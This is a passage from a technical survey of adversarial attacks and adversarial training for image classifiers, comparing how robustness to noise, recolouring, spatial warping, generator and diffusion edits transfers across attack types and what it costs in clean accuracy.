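Classifiers trained on noise, recolouring or spatial distortion do best against the attack they were trained on and mostly fail against the others. Training on generator edits gives moderate accuracy against all of them and does not lower accuracy on clean images. Perceptual training is nearly as accurate against the other attacks but lowers clean accuracy by 16.5 points relative to the original classifier.

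The protection is still partial, because the generator-trained classifier's union accuracy over these attacks cannot exceed 28.9%. Its 78.4% accuracy against generator edits is hard to interpret, because the attack sets no fixed limit on how far the settings may move, and more attack steps should reduce accuracy further. The recolouring results also depend on how long the attack searches, as they did for Dai and colleagues' network.

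Robustness to small L2 changes transferred poorly to generator edits. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 defended by randomised smoothing, a certified defence which guarantees that the prediction won't change within a certain L2 distance of the input. Accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 37.8% under noise-variable edits and 21.7% under style edits. The guarantee still held, because the edited images were outside that distance.

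### Learning which edits to allow

StyleGAN's layers separate coarse features from fine ones, which may not be the division a developer needs, so some groups have trained a network to produce one chosen kind of variation. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) defines the threat model through a conditional generator, which takes a photograph and a short code and returns an altered version of the photograph. The allowed images are those generated from codes inside a limited region. Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional variational autoencoder, a common type of generator, meets their criteria for a good perturbation set. Training on such sets gave classifiers robustness to image corruptions and lighting changes, some of it formally guaranteed, and also improved accuracy on ordinary images.

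The guarantee covers only images the generator can produce, so the quality of that learned set matters as much as the proof. If the generator learned lighting from a few hundred scenes lit from the left, a certificate that covers every allowed code still does not cover a scene lit from the right.

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) uses the same min-max objective with a "model of natural variation" in place of pixel noise. The developer can specify this model by hand, as with a rotation, or learn it from data. The paper reports robustness gains on datasets that played no part in training. The chapter on this method in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* includes tests that use a model of variation learned on handwritten digits to alter images from other datasets. If this works widely, a developer could learn a model of a change such as snowfall once and reuse it for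 many classifiers.

In attribute-guided adversarial training, by Gokhale and colleagues, the developer specifies the edits more fully by naming the attributes that may vary. The search then changes their values to make new pictures, so that the classifier is trained on as much of the attribute space as possible. *Robust Deep Learning Models Against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (2023) argues that such edits reduce accuracy less than pixel-level attacks do, especially when few attributes are available, and proposes combining attribute changes with pixel noise. This criticism concerns the attack's strength more than its usefulness. A developer whose classifier will face odd lighting but no adversary may be content with an attack that finds realistic failures, even if it finds fewer of them.

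The choice of attributes also affects how strong the attack is. *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (2023) edits faces through a list of attributes, and a list of 20 gave a higher success rate in fewer steps than a smaller list. Before the search, the researchers removed attributes that were a classifier's target or overlapped with one, such as eyeglasses and lipstick. Training on these edits gave a clean accuracy of 99.52%, compared with 99.63% for ordinary training and 99.54% for training on PGD noise. So generator edits do not always improve clean accuracy, although a classifier this accurate has little room to improve.

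### When the edit changes the class

Removing the target attribute from the list of editable attributes is sensible, but editing related attributes can still change the correct label. One of the classifiers in *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* predicts whether a face is "attractive", a label that reflects the annotators' opinions. The 20 editable attributes include heavy make-up, rosy cheeks and a big nose. Annotators might well have labelled the edited face differently, but if the classifier's prediction changed in the same way, the attack would count it as an error.

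Gowal and colleagues disagree with Poursaeed and colleagues about coarse codes for a similar reason. Gowal and colleagues leave these codes unchanged because they may depend on the label. Poursaeed and colleagues reply that coarse stylistic changes do not alter the label, giving gender as an example. Whether the label changes depends on the task. A generator trained only on bedrooms produces a bedroom from almost any code, so even large changes preserve the scene label. For a smile detector, however, a coarse change to the mouth can change the correct label.

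To check whether the edits preserved labels, Poursaeed and colleagues showed each of 4,800 edited LSUN pictures to three online workers. The majority vote matched the intended label for 99.7% of noise edits and 98.7% of style edits. Some of the mismatched style edits were unrecognisable.

That error rate is low, but it can matter more as training proceeds. All of the edits fooled the original classifier, and 21.6% still fooled the trained one. If 1.3% of the edits really change the class, and the trained classifier gives those edits the same new labels as people do, then about 6% of its remaining "errors" are correct answers, and training penalises each one. A search for high loss will favour these edits, because a good classifier should not give them their original label. A developer should therefore have people check the edits that still fool the classifier late in training, instead of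 a random sample from the start.

Checking pictures automatically with another classifier can lead to lower clean accuracy. An earlier attack by Song and colleagues (2018) searches a generator's latent code for pictures that the target classifier gets wrong while a second classifier, built into the generator's training, still gives the intended label. When Poursaeed and colleagues trained on such pictures, clean accuracy fell from 99.5% to 98.2% on handwritten digits, from 97.8% to 96.4% on house numbers and from 98.0% to 96.9% on CelebA. They attribute the drop to the selection rule, because pictures on which two classifiers disagree tend to be poor ones. The training does defend against the same attack, raising accuracy on the digits under that attack from 12.8% to 84.5%.

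A few signs suggest that edits have changed the true class of some images. Errors on clean images are concentrated between similar classes, such as limes and lemons. Loss on edited images stops falling while loss on clean images rises. People who label the edited images without seeing the intended label often agree with the classifier.

### Poor reconstructions and missing textures

Encoding and decoding a photograph never reproduces it exactly. A portrait may lose an earring or the texture of a knitted hat. A classifier trained mostly on decoded pictures can learn to rely on their smoothness and do worse on real photographs. The AdvMix results show no such loss, perhaps because shrinking the pictures to 64 pixels hides most of the errors, so the problem could appear at full resolution.

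Reconstruction errors also complicate testing. Gowal and colleagues' edited pictures all pass through the generator, so a classifier's mistake may be due to the new colouring or to the reconstruction. An easy check is to measure accuracy on pictures decoded from the unedited codes. Any gap between this figure and accuracy on the original photographs is due to the generator. Generating pictures from scratch avoids reconstruction errors, but the pictures can still look artificial. In Poursaeed and colleagues' study, workers judged 74.7% of StyleGAN's unedited pictures to be real, and 70.8% of those with style edits.

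The third failure is a generator that produces only some of the textures or colours an attacker can use. To create this failure, Gowal and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue, trained StyleGAN on sets with different proportions of red, and used each generator to train a simple linear classifier. The test digits were split evenly among the three colours.

| Accuracy (%) on evenly coloured digits | Generator trained on equal colours | 99% red | 99.9% red |
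|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | 88.55 | 83.18 | 53.56 |
| AdvMix | 85.07 | 85.02 | 85.00 |

Random mixing seldom draws rare colours, so at 99.9% red the classifier hardly saw any others. AdvMix's accuracy stayed at 85% at every level of colour bias. Its five random starts cannot explain this alone, because if the generator draws another colour once in a thousand times, five draws will include green or blue for only 0.5% of the training digits. Much of the effect must come from the gradient steps or from the preference for high-loss pictures. With equal colours, random mixing was 3.5 points better, which Gowal and colleagues attribute to unstable adversarial training. With a convolutional network and a wider range of colours, the difference at the most biased setting was only about a point, 97.63% against 98.79%.

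Searching the generator's latent codes can make up for colours it rarely produces, but not for ones it cannot produce. StyleGAN trained on celebrity faces will never draw a face with the texture of tree bark, whatever the code, so AdvMix doesn't train the classifier against an attack that uses that texture. One way to find such gaps is to encode pictures with unusual surfaces and see whether the generator reproduces them. If it replaces bark with skin, the training set lacks that texture. A more direct test is to attack the trained classifier with tAdv, which takes its textures from photographs and so isn't limited to what the generator has learned.

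### Diffusion models

Recent attacks use diffusion models, which can generate a much wider range of images than StyleGAN. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, usually guided by a text description, until a picture remains. The attacker can alter the half-finished picture between steps.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, start from a text description rather than a photograph. Optimising the starting noise through the whole chain of steps takes a lot of computation. They also point out that when the final picture fools the classifier, the search may have broken the generator, so that it drew something other than what the text describes. Their method estimates the finished picture at each stage with one to four large steps, attacks that estimate, and limits how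 far the result may drift from an unattacked version. Unclear borders between classes make the attacks hard to score, so they evaluate them with a hierarchy of labels.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, convert a real photograph to noise and change it slightly as a diffusion model removes the noise. The attack uses only the classifier's output probabilities. With 720 queries per image, it reduced the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers to 12.1%. It can also steer the picture towards the class that the classifier currently ranks second. With each of six search methods, adding this steering lowered average accuracy by a further 4.1 to 15.3 points. But strong steering can put features of the other class into the picture, and training on such pictures with their original labels would teach the classifier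 to ignore real evidence. Chen and colleagues' alternative is to slightly change the encoded form of the original description, which preserves image quality better but needs more queries.

These attacks would be slow to train on. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so 720 queries per photograph would require over 900 million classifier runs per epoch, in addition to running the diffusion model. Developers can use their own network's gradients, which should reduce the number of classifier runs but not the number of denoising steps. Generating the pictures once, in advance, would take much less computation but would probably give less protection, as pre-generated edits did in Hsiung and colleagues' composite experiments.

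## Testing the trained model on attacks it was not trained on

Poursaeed and colleagues reported their LSUN results in a table with one row for each kind of training and one column for each test attack, which is the usual way to measure transfer. A developer who has trained a classifier on recoloured pictures attacks it with noise, spatial distortion and other edits, then compares its row with those of classifiers trained on other attack families. The comparison is fair only if the classifiers differ only in their training attack and every test attack is strong.

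### Building the table

Besides the colour-trained network, the table needs rows for two baselines. An undefended network gives the starting point, and a network trained only on pixel noise is needed to tell whether colour training has any effect that ordinary adversarial training would not. All the networks should have the same architecture, starting weights and number of epochs. The columns should include the source family, to confirm that the training worked, and StAdv, as a comparison without colour. Each cell needs a stated limit and number of search steps.

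The developer must keep the target attacks out of every training decision. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019; current benchmark from the 2023 revision) forbids the defender any access to the test attacks, so the developer can't use target scores to pick the best epoch or the strength of a penalty. The paper supplies eleven further attacks for such tuning.

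The tester must also attack the trained network itself, because altered images made for another network are much weaker. Kaufmann and colleagues made images with eight attacks against a ResNet-50 and ran them through a ViT-small, a transformer classifier, which kept 60.0% accuracy on average. When they ran the same attacks directly against the ViT-small, it kept 6.5%.

Each attack family should be tested at several limits. At a single limit, all the networks may score near zero or near their clean accuracy, and then they can't be usefully compared. Several limits also help check the attack, because accuracy that barely falls as the limit rises is a warning sign that the attack is too weak. Kaufmann and colleagues tested DINOv2, a large vision model that Meta trained on unlabelled pictures, with ordinary PGD at noise limits of 2, 4 and 8 levels. Its ImageNet accuracy was 16.7%, 15.3% and 14.4%,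 a drop of only 2.3 points as the limit quadrupled. Stronger gradient attacks reduced it to 0.0% at all three limits. Over the same range, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on noise fell from 46.8% to 23.9% under PGD, and the stronger attacks lowered it by only another 3 to 6 points.

Limits on attacks from different families have no common unit, so we can't tell whether 0.06 per channel in CIELUV is a bigger change than 8 levels of noise. Accuracy of 45% against the first and 30% against the second therefore doesn't mean that the network resists recolouring better. Comparisons down a column are safer because all the networks face the same attack.

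The tester should record, for every image, which attacks it survived, because union accuracy can't be worked out from the single scores. If a network keeps $a_1,\dots,a_k$ per cent against $k$ attacks, its union accuracy $U$ satisfies only

$$\max\big(0,\;a_1+\dots+a_k-100(k-1)\big)\;\le\;U\;\le\;\min(a_1,\dots,a_k).$$

With scores of 50%, 40% and 30%, the union could be anything from 0 to 30%.

Papers also differ in how they calculate the accuracies in their tables. Laidlaw and Feizi score each attack separately. Dai and colleagues define an unforeseen attacker as one who can do everything the training attacker can and more, so in most of their tables an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under both the source attack and the target attack. Accuracy in those tables therefore can't exceed accuracy on the source attack. For example, a VGG-16 that they trained on noise scored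 45.42% on recolouring by this rule and 62.24% on recolouring alone.

Some training runs need repeating because transfer scores can vary by several points with the random seed alone. Dai and colleagues trained the same L2 network, with their variation penalty, from three random seeds. Its accuracy against the source attack was 67.39%, with a standard deviation of 0.29 points. Against StAdv, which was not used in training, its accuracy was 33.70%, with a standard deviation of 5.27 points. Rerunning the test attacks with different seeds matters less. Kaufmann and colleagues found a standard deviation of at most 0.1 points in their average score over five attack seeds.

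### The 2019 results on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw and Feizi trained a separate ResNet-32 on each of recolouring, noise and StAdv, and on every combination of them, then attacked each network with 300 search steps. Recolouring is the CIELUV version of ReColorAdv, limited to 0.06 per channel, and noise has an L-infinity limit of 8 levels. The average and the cap on union accuracy below follow from the three single-attack scores. In the last column, the attacker applies all three changes to the same picture.

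| Accuracy (%), by training attack | Clean | Recolouring | Noise | StAdv | Average of the three | Union, at most | All three applied together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recolouring | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Noise | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 32.4 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| StAdv | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 11.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
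| Recolouring and StAdv | 89.5 | 23.0 | 0.7 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Recolouring and noise | 88.5 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| StAdv and noise | 82.1 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 21.9 | 33.3 | 21.9 | 4.1 |
| Recolouring, StAdv and noise | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Noise, with TRADES (larger network) | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 46.5 | 26.6 | 5.7 |

Compared with the undefended network, the recolour-trained network gained 42.8 points of accuracy against recolouring, 5.7 against noise and 2.7 against StAdv. Its average accuracy of 18.4% across the three attacks overstates its general robustness, because more than four fifths of that figure comes from the attack it was trained on. If an attacker can pick the most effective of the three for each picture, its accuracy is at most 3.6%.

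StAdv training transferred just as poorly, with 8.0% accuracy against recolouring and 0.5% against noise. Noise training transferred better, with 50.6% against recolouring, which was more than the network trained on recolouring kept. Against StAdv, the noise-trained network kept 16.0% and the recolour-trained network 3.6%.

None of these networks withstands the three changes together. The noise-trained one drops to 2.2%. Laidlaw and Feizi prove for a simple greyscale case that combining two kinds of change lets the attacker make pictures that neither kind allows alone. Suppose every pixel has the value 200, and the attacker may darken the whole picture by up to 10% and then move each pixel by up to 8 levels. The attacker can then set one pixel to 188 and the rest to 180. Noise alone can't lower a pixel by 20 levels, and darkening alone can't give equal pixels different values. The combinations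 are also hard to see. When Laidlaw and Feizi combined recolouring with noise, the error rate rose greatly, while LPIPS, a neural-network estimate of how different two pictures look to people, rose little and sometimes fell.

The last column also overstates the robustness of the network trained on recolouring and noise, which kept 4.6% accuracy under the combined attack but 2.7% under StAdv alone. An attacker who may apply all three changes can leave two of them at zero, so the combined attack should be at least as harmful as StAdv alone. The joint search missed attacks that the narrower search found, much as Hsiung and colleagues' joint search did later. A tester can check any table for this fault without extra computation, by looking for a set of allowed changes that gives higher accuracy than a smaller set it contains.

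### Why noise training did better against recolouring

Laidlaw and Feizi point to the overlap between the noise and recolouring attacks. Both change pixel values in place, while StAdv moves the pixels. This is a good explanation for why noise training helps against recolouring and StAdv training hardly does. But the overlap alone would suggest that recolour training also helps against noise, and the recolour-trained network kept only 5.7% accuracy against noise.

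The difference may arise because the noise attacker has many more ways to alter a picture. It can change all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture independently, while ReColorAdv is limited to a single smooth colour function, which allows far fewer kinds of change but larger ones. Noise training includes small changes of every pattern, even smooth ones that resemble a recolouring, whereas recolour training never includes the scattered patterns that noise attacks use.

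The strength of the training is another possible cause. In the table, all four networks whose training included recolouring have a clean accuracy of at least 88.5%, while the three ResNet-32s trained without it have at most 84.8%. Strong adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so the small loss with recolouring fits the earlier suggestion that the recolouring search produces pictures the network only just gets wrong.

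The network trained on StAdv and noise together kept 42.7% accuracy against recolouring, which was not in its training. When Laidlaw and Feizi added recolouring to the training, accuracy against recolouring fell to 17.2%, and accuracy against noise fell from 35.4% to 7.3%. This suggests that the searches did not always find the worst pictures, because adding an attack to the training should not make a network weaker against that attack. Clean accuracy rose by 6.8 points, whereas it should have fallen if the ResNet-32 was too small to resist all three attacks at once.

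Laidlaw and Feizi's results with 100 test steps, the number they used in training, point the same way.

| Accuracy (%), by training attack | Noise, 100 steps | Noise, 300 steps | Recolouring, 100 steps | Recolouring, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 32.2 | 30.6 | 55.4 | 50.6 |
| StAdv and noise | 36.5 | 35.4 | 47.7 | 42.7 |
| Recolouring | 6.8 | 5.7 | 50.2 | 45.8 |
| Recolouring and noise | 21.4 | 7.5 | 25.4 | 19.5 |
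| Recolouring, StAdv and noise | 18.0 | 7.3 | 22.6 | 17.2 |

The networks trained on noise without recolouring lost about a point against noise when the search was three times as long. Those trained on recolouring and noise combined lost 11 to 14 points, more than half of their robustness. They had apparently adapted to a search of 100 steps, as Dai and colleagues' ResNet-18 later adapted to one of ten. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that a combined attack has more settings to optimise and so needs more steps, which makes efficient training difficult.

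Every network in the table lost 4 to 6 points against recolouring when the search was longer. The noise-trained network led the recolour-trained one by about 5 points at both search lengths, so its lead doesn't seem to depend on search length.

The TRADES row's apparent lead is weak evidence about the choice of training attack or loss, because its network is a WideResNet, much larger than the ResNet-32 in the other rows. Mądry and colleagues had already found that larger networks gain more from adversarial training. A fair comparison would train the WideResNet on recolouring as well.

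### Training on every attack at once

In a 2019 experiment, training on all the attacks failed to remedy weak transfer. The network trained on recolouring, noise and StAdv together had 17.2% accuracy against recolouring, 7.3% against noise and 3.5% against StAdv. Networks trained on only one of these attacks had 45.8%, 30.6% and 26.2% accuracy, respectively, against the attack they were trained on.

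Dai and colleagues had more success with MAX training, a method from Tramèr and Boneh. For each picture, the developer runs every attack separately and trains on the result with the highest loss. Laidlaw and Feizi instead applied the attacks one after another to the same picture and optimised all their settings together. The test limits for noise were wider than in 2019, at 12 levels for L-infinity and 1 for L2. The union figures were calculated from per-image results.

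| Accuracy (%) after MAX training | Clean | L-infinity noise | L2 noise | StAdv | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 77.81 | 41.76 | 36.74 | 38.90 | 63.99 | 27.23 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 67.26 | 29.00 | 41.48 | 42.98 | 59.11 | 26.12 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 80.98 | 29.78 | 38.25 | 9.83 | 57.60 | 4.98 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNette | 69.32 | 38.57 | 64.36 | 57.04 | 59.34 | 37.25 |
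| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 52.06 | 13.29 | 19.35 | 8.01 | 26.42 | 5.04 |

(ImageNette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes.)

One network can therefore have useful robustness to recolouring, noise and distortion together, so the 2019 failure did not show that these defences are incompatible. Network size may partly explain that failure, since a ResNet-18 has about eleven million weights and a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 has under half a million. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the largest network here, the WideResNet, had a union accuracy of only 4.98%. Dai and colleagues suspect that 100 epochs were too few for it.

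Every test attack was also used in training, so these scores don't measure transfer. Dai and colleagues treat them as an upper bound for networks trained on only one attack. Their ResNet-18s trained with the variation penalty on L2 or L-infinity noise had union accuracies of 11.27% and 10.58%, respectively, against the same four attacks, compared with 27.23% for MAX training. The clean accuracies of those two networks were 85.21% and 72.91%, compared with 77.81% for the MAX-trained network.

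### Later tests of recolour-trained networks

In 2022, Dai and colleagues repeated the most relevant test, training ResNet-18s on recolouring or StAdv alone and attacking them with all four families. They lowered the noise limits to 4 levels for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2, and generated the noise with AutoAttack. They counted an image as robust only if it also survived the attack used in training.

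| Accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, by training attack | L-infinity noise | L2 noise | StAdv | Recolouring | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolouring | 5.38 | 3.07 | 0.00 | 21.75 | 0.00 |
| Recolouring, with penalty (λ = 1) | 26.81 | 20.03 | 0.20 | 66.02 | 0.17 |
| StAdv | 3.57 | 5.63 | 12.62 | 3.27 | 0.96 |
| StAdv, with penalty (λ = 1) | 5.83 | 9.97 | 31.09 | 13.10 | 4.44 |

After plain recolour training, the network was 3.07% accurate against L2 noise. Its accuracy against L2 noise alone may be somewhat higher, because it classified only 39.11% of the images correctly under the source attack. Its L-infinity accuracy, 5.38%, is close to the 5.7% from 2019, even though the limit was half as large. Poursaeed and colleagues' recolour-trained classifier did about as poorly on LSUN. Across three groups of networks and two datasets, ordinary training on ReColorAdv gave little protection against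 pixel noise and almost none against spatial distortion.

The penalty raises accuracy to 26.81% against L-infinity noise and 20.03% against L2 noise, though an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on L2 noise at the same limit keeps 66.65%. The penalty gives no useful protection against StAdv, which still fools the penalised network on more than 99% of images. The robustness gained from better training on recolouring thus seems to transfer only to other changes in pixel values.

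Some of the 2022 figures for transfer in the opposite direction, from noise to colour, contradict each other. The L2-trained ResNet-18 kept 66.65% accuracy against its own attack, and 66.52% of images survived both that attack and recolouring, so recolouring added almost no errors. With the penalty, however, an L2-trained network has 67.30% of images surviving both attacks in one table and 60.07% surviving recolouring alone in another. An image that survives both also survives recolouring, so the first number can't be larger. On ImageNette, the corresponding figures are 75.26% and 44.99%. Networks trained with one or three L2 search steps also scored only 33% and 36% on recolouring, against 66.52% with ten, although their scores on the other attacks hardly differ. The recolouring attack was probably stronger in some runs than in others. The 50.6% from 2019, where all the networks faced the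 same 300-step search, is safer evidence that noise training helps against mild recolouring.

### A benchmark of attacks outside training

A table made for one defence has whichever columns its designers thought of. Kaufmann and colleagues built a common set, ImageNet-UA, with a smaller version for CIFAR-10. It has nineteen attacks, eighteen of them new. In each one, PGD searches over the settings of an edit within a limit. The headline score, UA2, is the plain average of the accuracy of a network $f$ over eight core attacks $A$, each at a medium limit $\epsilon_A$:

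$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_A,f)$$

Some of the core attacks overlay wood grain, snowflakes, coloured polygons or Gabor noise, which is a patterned noise. Others change the picture's JPEG compression, turn it into coarse blocks, warp it as StAdv does, or grey it out and shift the colour channels within horizontal bars. An attack in HSV space and an attack on texture are among the eleven extra attacks, so they do not affect the headline score.

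These attacks depend on gradient search. Average accuracy was 74.1% with 1,000 random trials per picture and 7.2% with gradient search. The choice of method can also reverse the ranking of networks. With random settings, a standard ResNet-50 kept 55.2% accuracy and one trained on L2 noise kept 43.2%. With optimised settings, the standard network kept 1.6% and the L2-trained one 13.9%.

Kaufmann and colleagues also checked whether attacked pictures keep their labels. Four people per picture chose the object from several options or marked the picture as too corrupted. The majority was right on 95.4% of clean pictures and 91.2% of attacked ones. Accuracy was lowest for the attack with shifted colour bars, at 80.2%. The check covered only the eight core attacks. The StAdv and tAdv studies did not ask people to identify the objects.

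The table ranks some of the ImageNet networks by UA2. Its last column gives the lowest of the eight accuracies, which the union accuracy cannot exceed.

| Network | Clean (%) | UA2 (%) | Union, at most (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ViT-large | 86.1 | 27.7 | 14.2 |
| ViT-base, trained on L-infinity noise (4 levels) | 76.8 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on L-infinity noise (4 levels) | 76.1 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
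| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on L2 noise (limit 5) | 56.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50, trained on L-infinity noise (8 levels) | 54.5 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix augmentation | 78.6 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The ranking suggests that network design and large-scale pretraining matter about as much as adversarial training, since ConvNeXt-V2-large beats both noise-trained ResNet-50s without adversarial training. DINOv2's first place is less certain, because the benchmark's attacks rely on the same PGD that failed against DINOv2 on noise, and a stronger optimiser might lower its UA2 as well. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend stronger attacks for later work.

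They also conclude that L2 training generalises better than L-infinity training. For the two ResNet-50s above, the whole difference in the eight-attack average comes from JPEG changes, against which the L2-trained network kept 39.7% and the L-infinity-trained one 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%. The conclusion may still hold, because L2 training also led on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, by 25.0% to 17.5%.

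Some methods did better than plain noise training. On CIFAR-10, L-infinity training at 8 levels reached a UA2 of 41.4%, which rose to 47.4% when combined with PixMix, an augmentation that blends training pictures with complex patterns. A method that uses a small network to generate training noise reached 51.1%, and noise training on 50 million generated pictures reached 51.2% to 51.5%. The paper's main text compares 51.1% with a baseline of 21.4%, but its detailed table includes an L-infinity network at 39.8%, so the real gain is 11.3 points. On the 100-class subset, perceptual training reached 26.2%, only 1.2 points above L2 training, and adding the variation penalty raised it to 29.5%.

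None of the methods in these rankings used colour or texture attacks in training. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 networks that others had trained on ReColorAdv and StAdv, but they report those results only in charts of the average over the core attacks. That average includes neither the HSV nor the texture attack.

### From one colour attack to another, and from colour to texture

Most of the evidence on recolour training concerns its transfer to noise or to StAdv. The closest test of transfer to a different colour attack comes from Laidlaw and Feizi, who also attacked their networks with ReColorAdv in RGB instead of CIELUV.

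| Accuracy (%), by training attack | Recolouring in CIELUV | Recolouring in RGB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| Recolouring in CIELUV | 45.8 | 43.5 |
| Noise | 50.6 | 74.9 |
| StAdv | 8.0 | 16.9 |
| Noise, with TRADES (larger network) | 59.2 | 81.3 |

The network trained on CIELUV recolouring kept nearly all of its robustness when the attack recoloured pictures in RGB instead. However, it was the only network taking colour pictures that was less robust to the RGB attack than to the CIELUV one. For the others, the RGB attack was weaker, often by a wide margin. Part of what the recolour-trained network learned was therefore specific to CIELUV. The two attacks also differ very little, because both apply a smooth colour function with a small limit.

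A hue shift is a much larger change than ReColorAdv can make at 0.06. At that limit ReColorAdv can't turn a red truck green, so training on it doesn't prepare a network for such a change. Results for noise-trained networks suggest that mild and drastic colour changes have little in common. Noise training helped a great deal against mild recolouring, but a noise-trained network did little better than an undefended one under Hosseini and Poovendran's large HSV shifts. In Hsiung and colleagues' tests, noise training made a ResNet-50 worse against hue changes. Laidlaw and Feizi did not test their recolour-trained network on HSV shifts, and Hosseini and Poovendran tested theirs only on HSV shifts. Dai and colleagues raised the recolouring limit but kept the same kind of attack.

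Recent work has come closer without filling the gap. The 2026 robot experiments with spotlights trained on one kind of colour change and tested on another, but they used random augmentation and a single task. The 2025 method of fine-tuning on each new attack includes recolouring in training, so its scores on recolouring do not measure transfer.

The missing test takes little computation. Trying the 756 hue and saturation shifts described earlier against a recolour-trained CIFAR-10 network takes 7.56 million classifier runs for the whole test set. The reverse test, ReColorAdv against a network trained on hue shifts, needs a long gradient search with several restarts. Results at two or three recolouring limits would show whether protection fades gradually or ends abruptly as the colours move further.

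There is even less evidence on whether robustness to colour attacks transfers to texture attacks. Poursaeed and colleagues' classifier, trained against recolouring, failed against generator edits, but these can change layout, lighting and colour as well as texture, so the failure can't be attributed to texture alone. Bhattad and colleagues tested their texture attack on a network trained against noise, but not on one trained against colour attacks.

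Kaufmann and colleagues' extra attacks would be a practical start. Their HSV attack adds a smoothed change to each region in HSV space, so it differs from both ReColorAdv and a uniform hue shift. Its limits on CIFAR-10 are 0.01 to 0.03. If hue runs from 0 to 1, the largest limit is about 11 degrees of the colour wheel, so the attack is mild. The texture attack draws the outlines of objects in black and fades everything else towards white, with the search choosing how much to fade each pixel. At their published settings, the HSV attack takes 20 search steps and the texture attack takes 30. Running both at three limits on all 10,000 test pictures needs 1.5 million gradient computations, about as many as 30 epochs of ordinary training.

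Even then, the texture column would cover only the removal of texture. A classifier could do well on whitened silhouettes, which contain no misleading patterns, and still call a cat a fox when tAdv gives it a fox's fur. A full test of transfer from colour to texture also needs tAdv run directly against the colour-trained network, with people checking which of the successful attack images still show the original object.

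## Accuracy on clean images and whether the model stops using the cue

A classifier trained on images with altered colours can become robust in two ways. It can learn that a ship may be any colour but still use colour where it helps, for example to tell lemons from limes, or it can stop using colour. Accuracy on an ordinary test set will barely differ between these outcomes if colour decides the label of only a few images. A developer therefore needs to measure how much accuracy the training lost on clean images, and then test whether the classifier still uses colour.

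### What the training costs on unaltered pictures

The table compares the published accuracy losses. The combined networks were trained with edits applied in random orders, and a negative loss is a gain.

| Clean accuracy (%) | Standard training | Noise training | Training on edits | Points lost against standard | Points lost against noise training | Errors, as a multiple of standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
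| HSV augmentation, VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | – | 89.9 | 3.7 | – | 1.6 |
| ReColorAdv, ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 84.8 | 88.7 | 3.5 | −3.9 | 1.4 |
| Combined, ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 87.0 | 82.3 | 12.9 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Combined, WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 84.9 | 83.4 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Combined, ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 62.4 | 60.0 | 16.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Combined, WideResNet-34, SVHN | 95.4 | 90.3 | 93.4 | 2.0 | −3.1 | 1.4 |

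The measured loss of clean accuracy depends most on the choice of baseline. On CIFAR-10, combined training lowers the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 4.7 points compared with training on noise alone, and by 12.9 points compared with ordinary training. For a developer who needs noise robustness anyway, adding the semantic edits therefore lowers accuracy by 4.7 points. A developer who worries only about colour loses the full 12.9 points, nearly two thirds of which comes from making the network robust to noise.

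The same drop in accuracy also increases errors by a larger proportion when a model starts out more accurate. The VGG16 started with a 6.4% error rate, so losing 3.7 percentage points of accuracy increased its errors by 58%. The ImageNet network started at 23.9%, so losing 16.1 points increased its errors by only 67%.

The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet-34 was 1.2 points less accurate than the ResNet-50 after standard training but 1.1 points more accurate after the same combined training, so it lost 2.3 points less.

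The starting weights also affect clean accuracy. When Hsiung and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34 on pre-generated edits, it ended at 88.1% clean accuracy starting from standard weights and 85.4% starting from noise-trained weights. Their main recipe starts from a noise-trained network, which has already lost clean accuracy before training on colour edits begins.

Hosseini and Poovendran included unaltered pictures in training, as did Laidlaw and Feizi, but Hsiung and colleagues did not. Mixing some in might recover part of the 4.7 points, but it might also reduce robustness.

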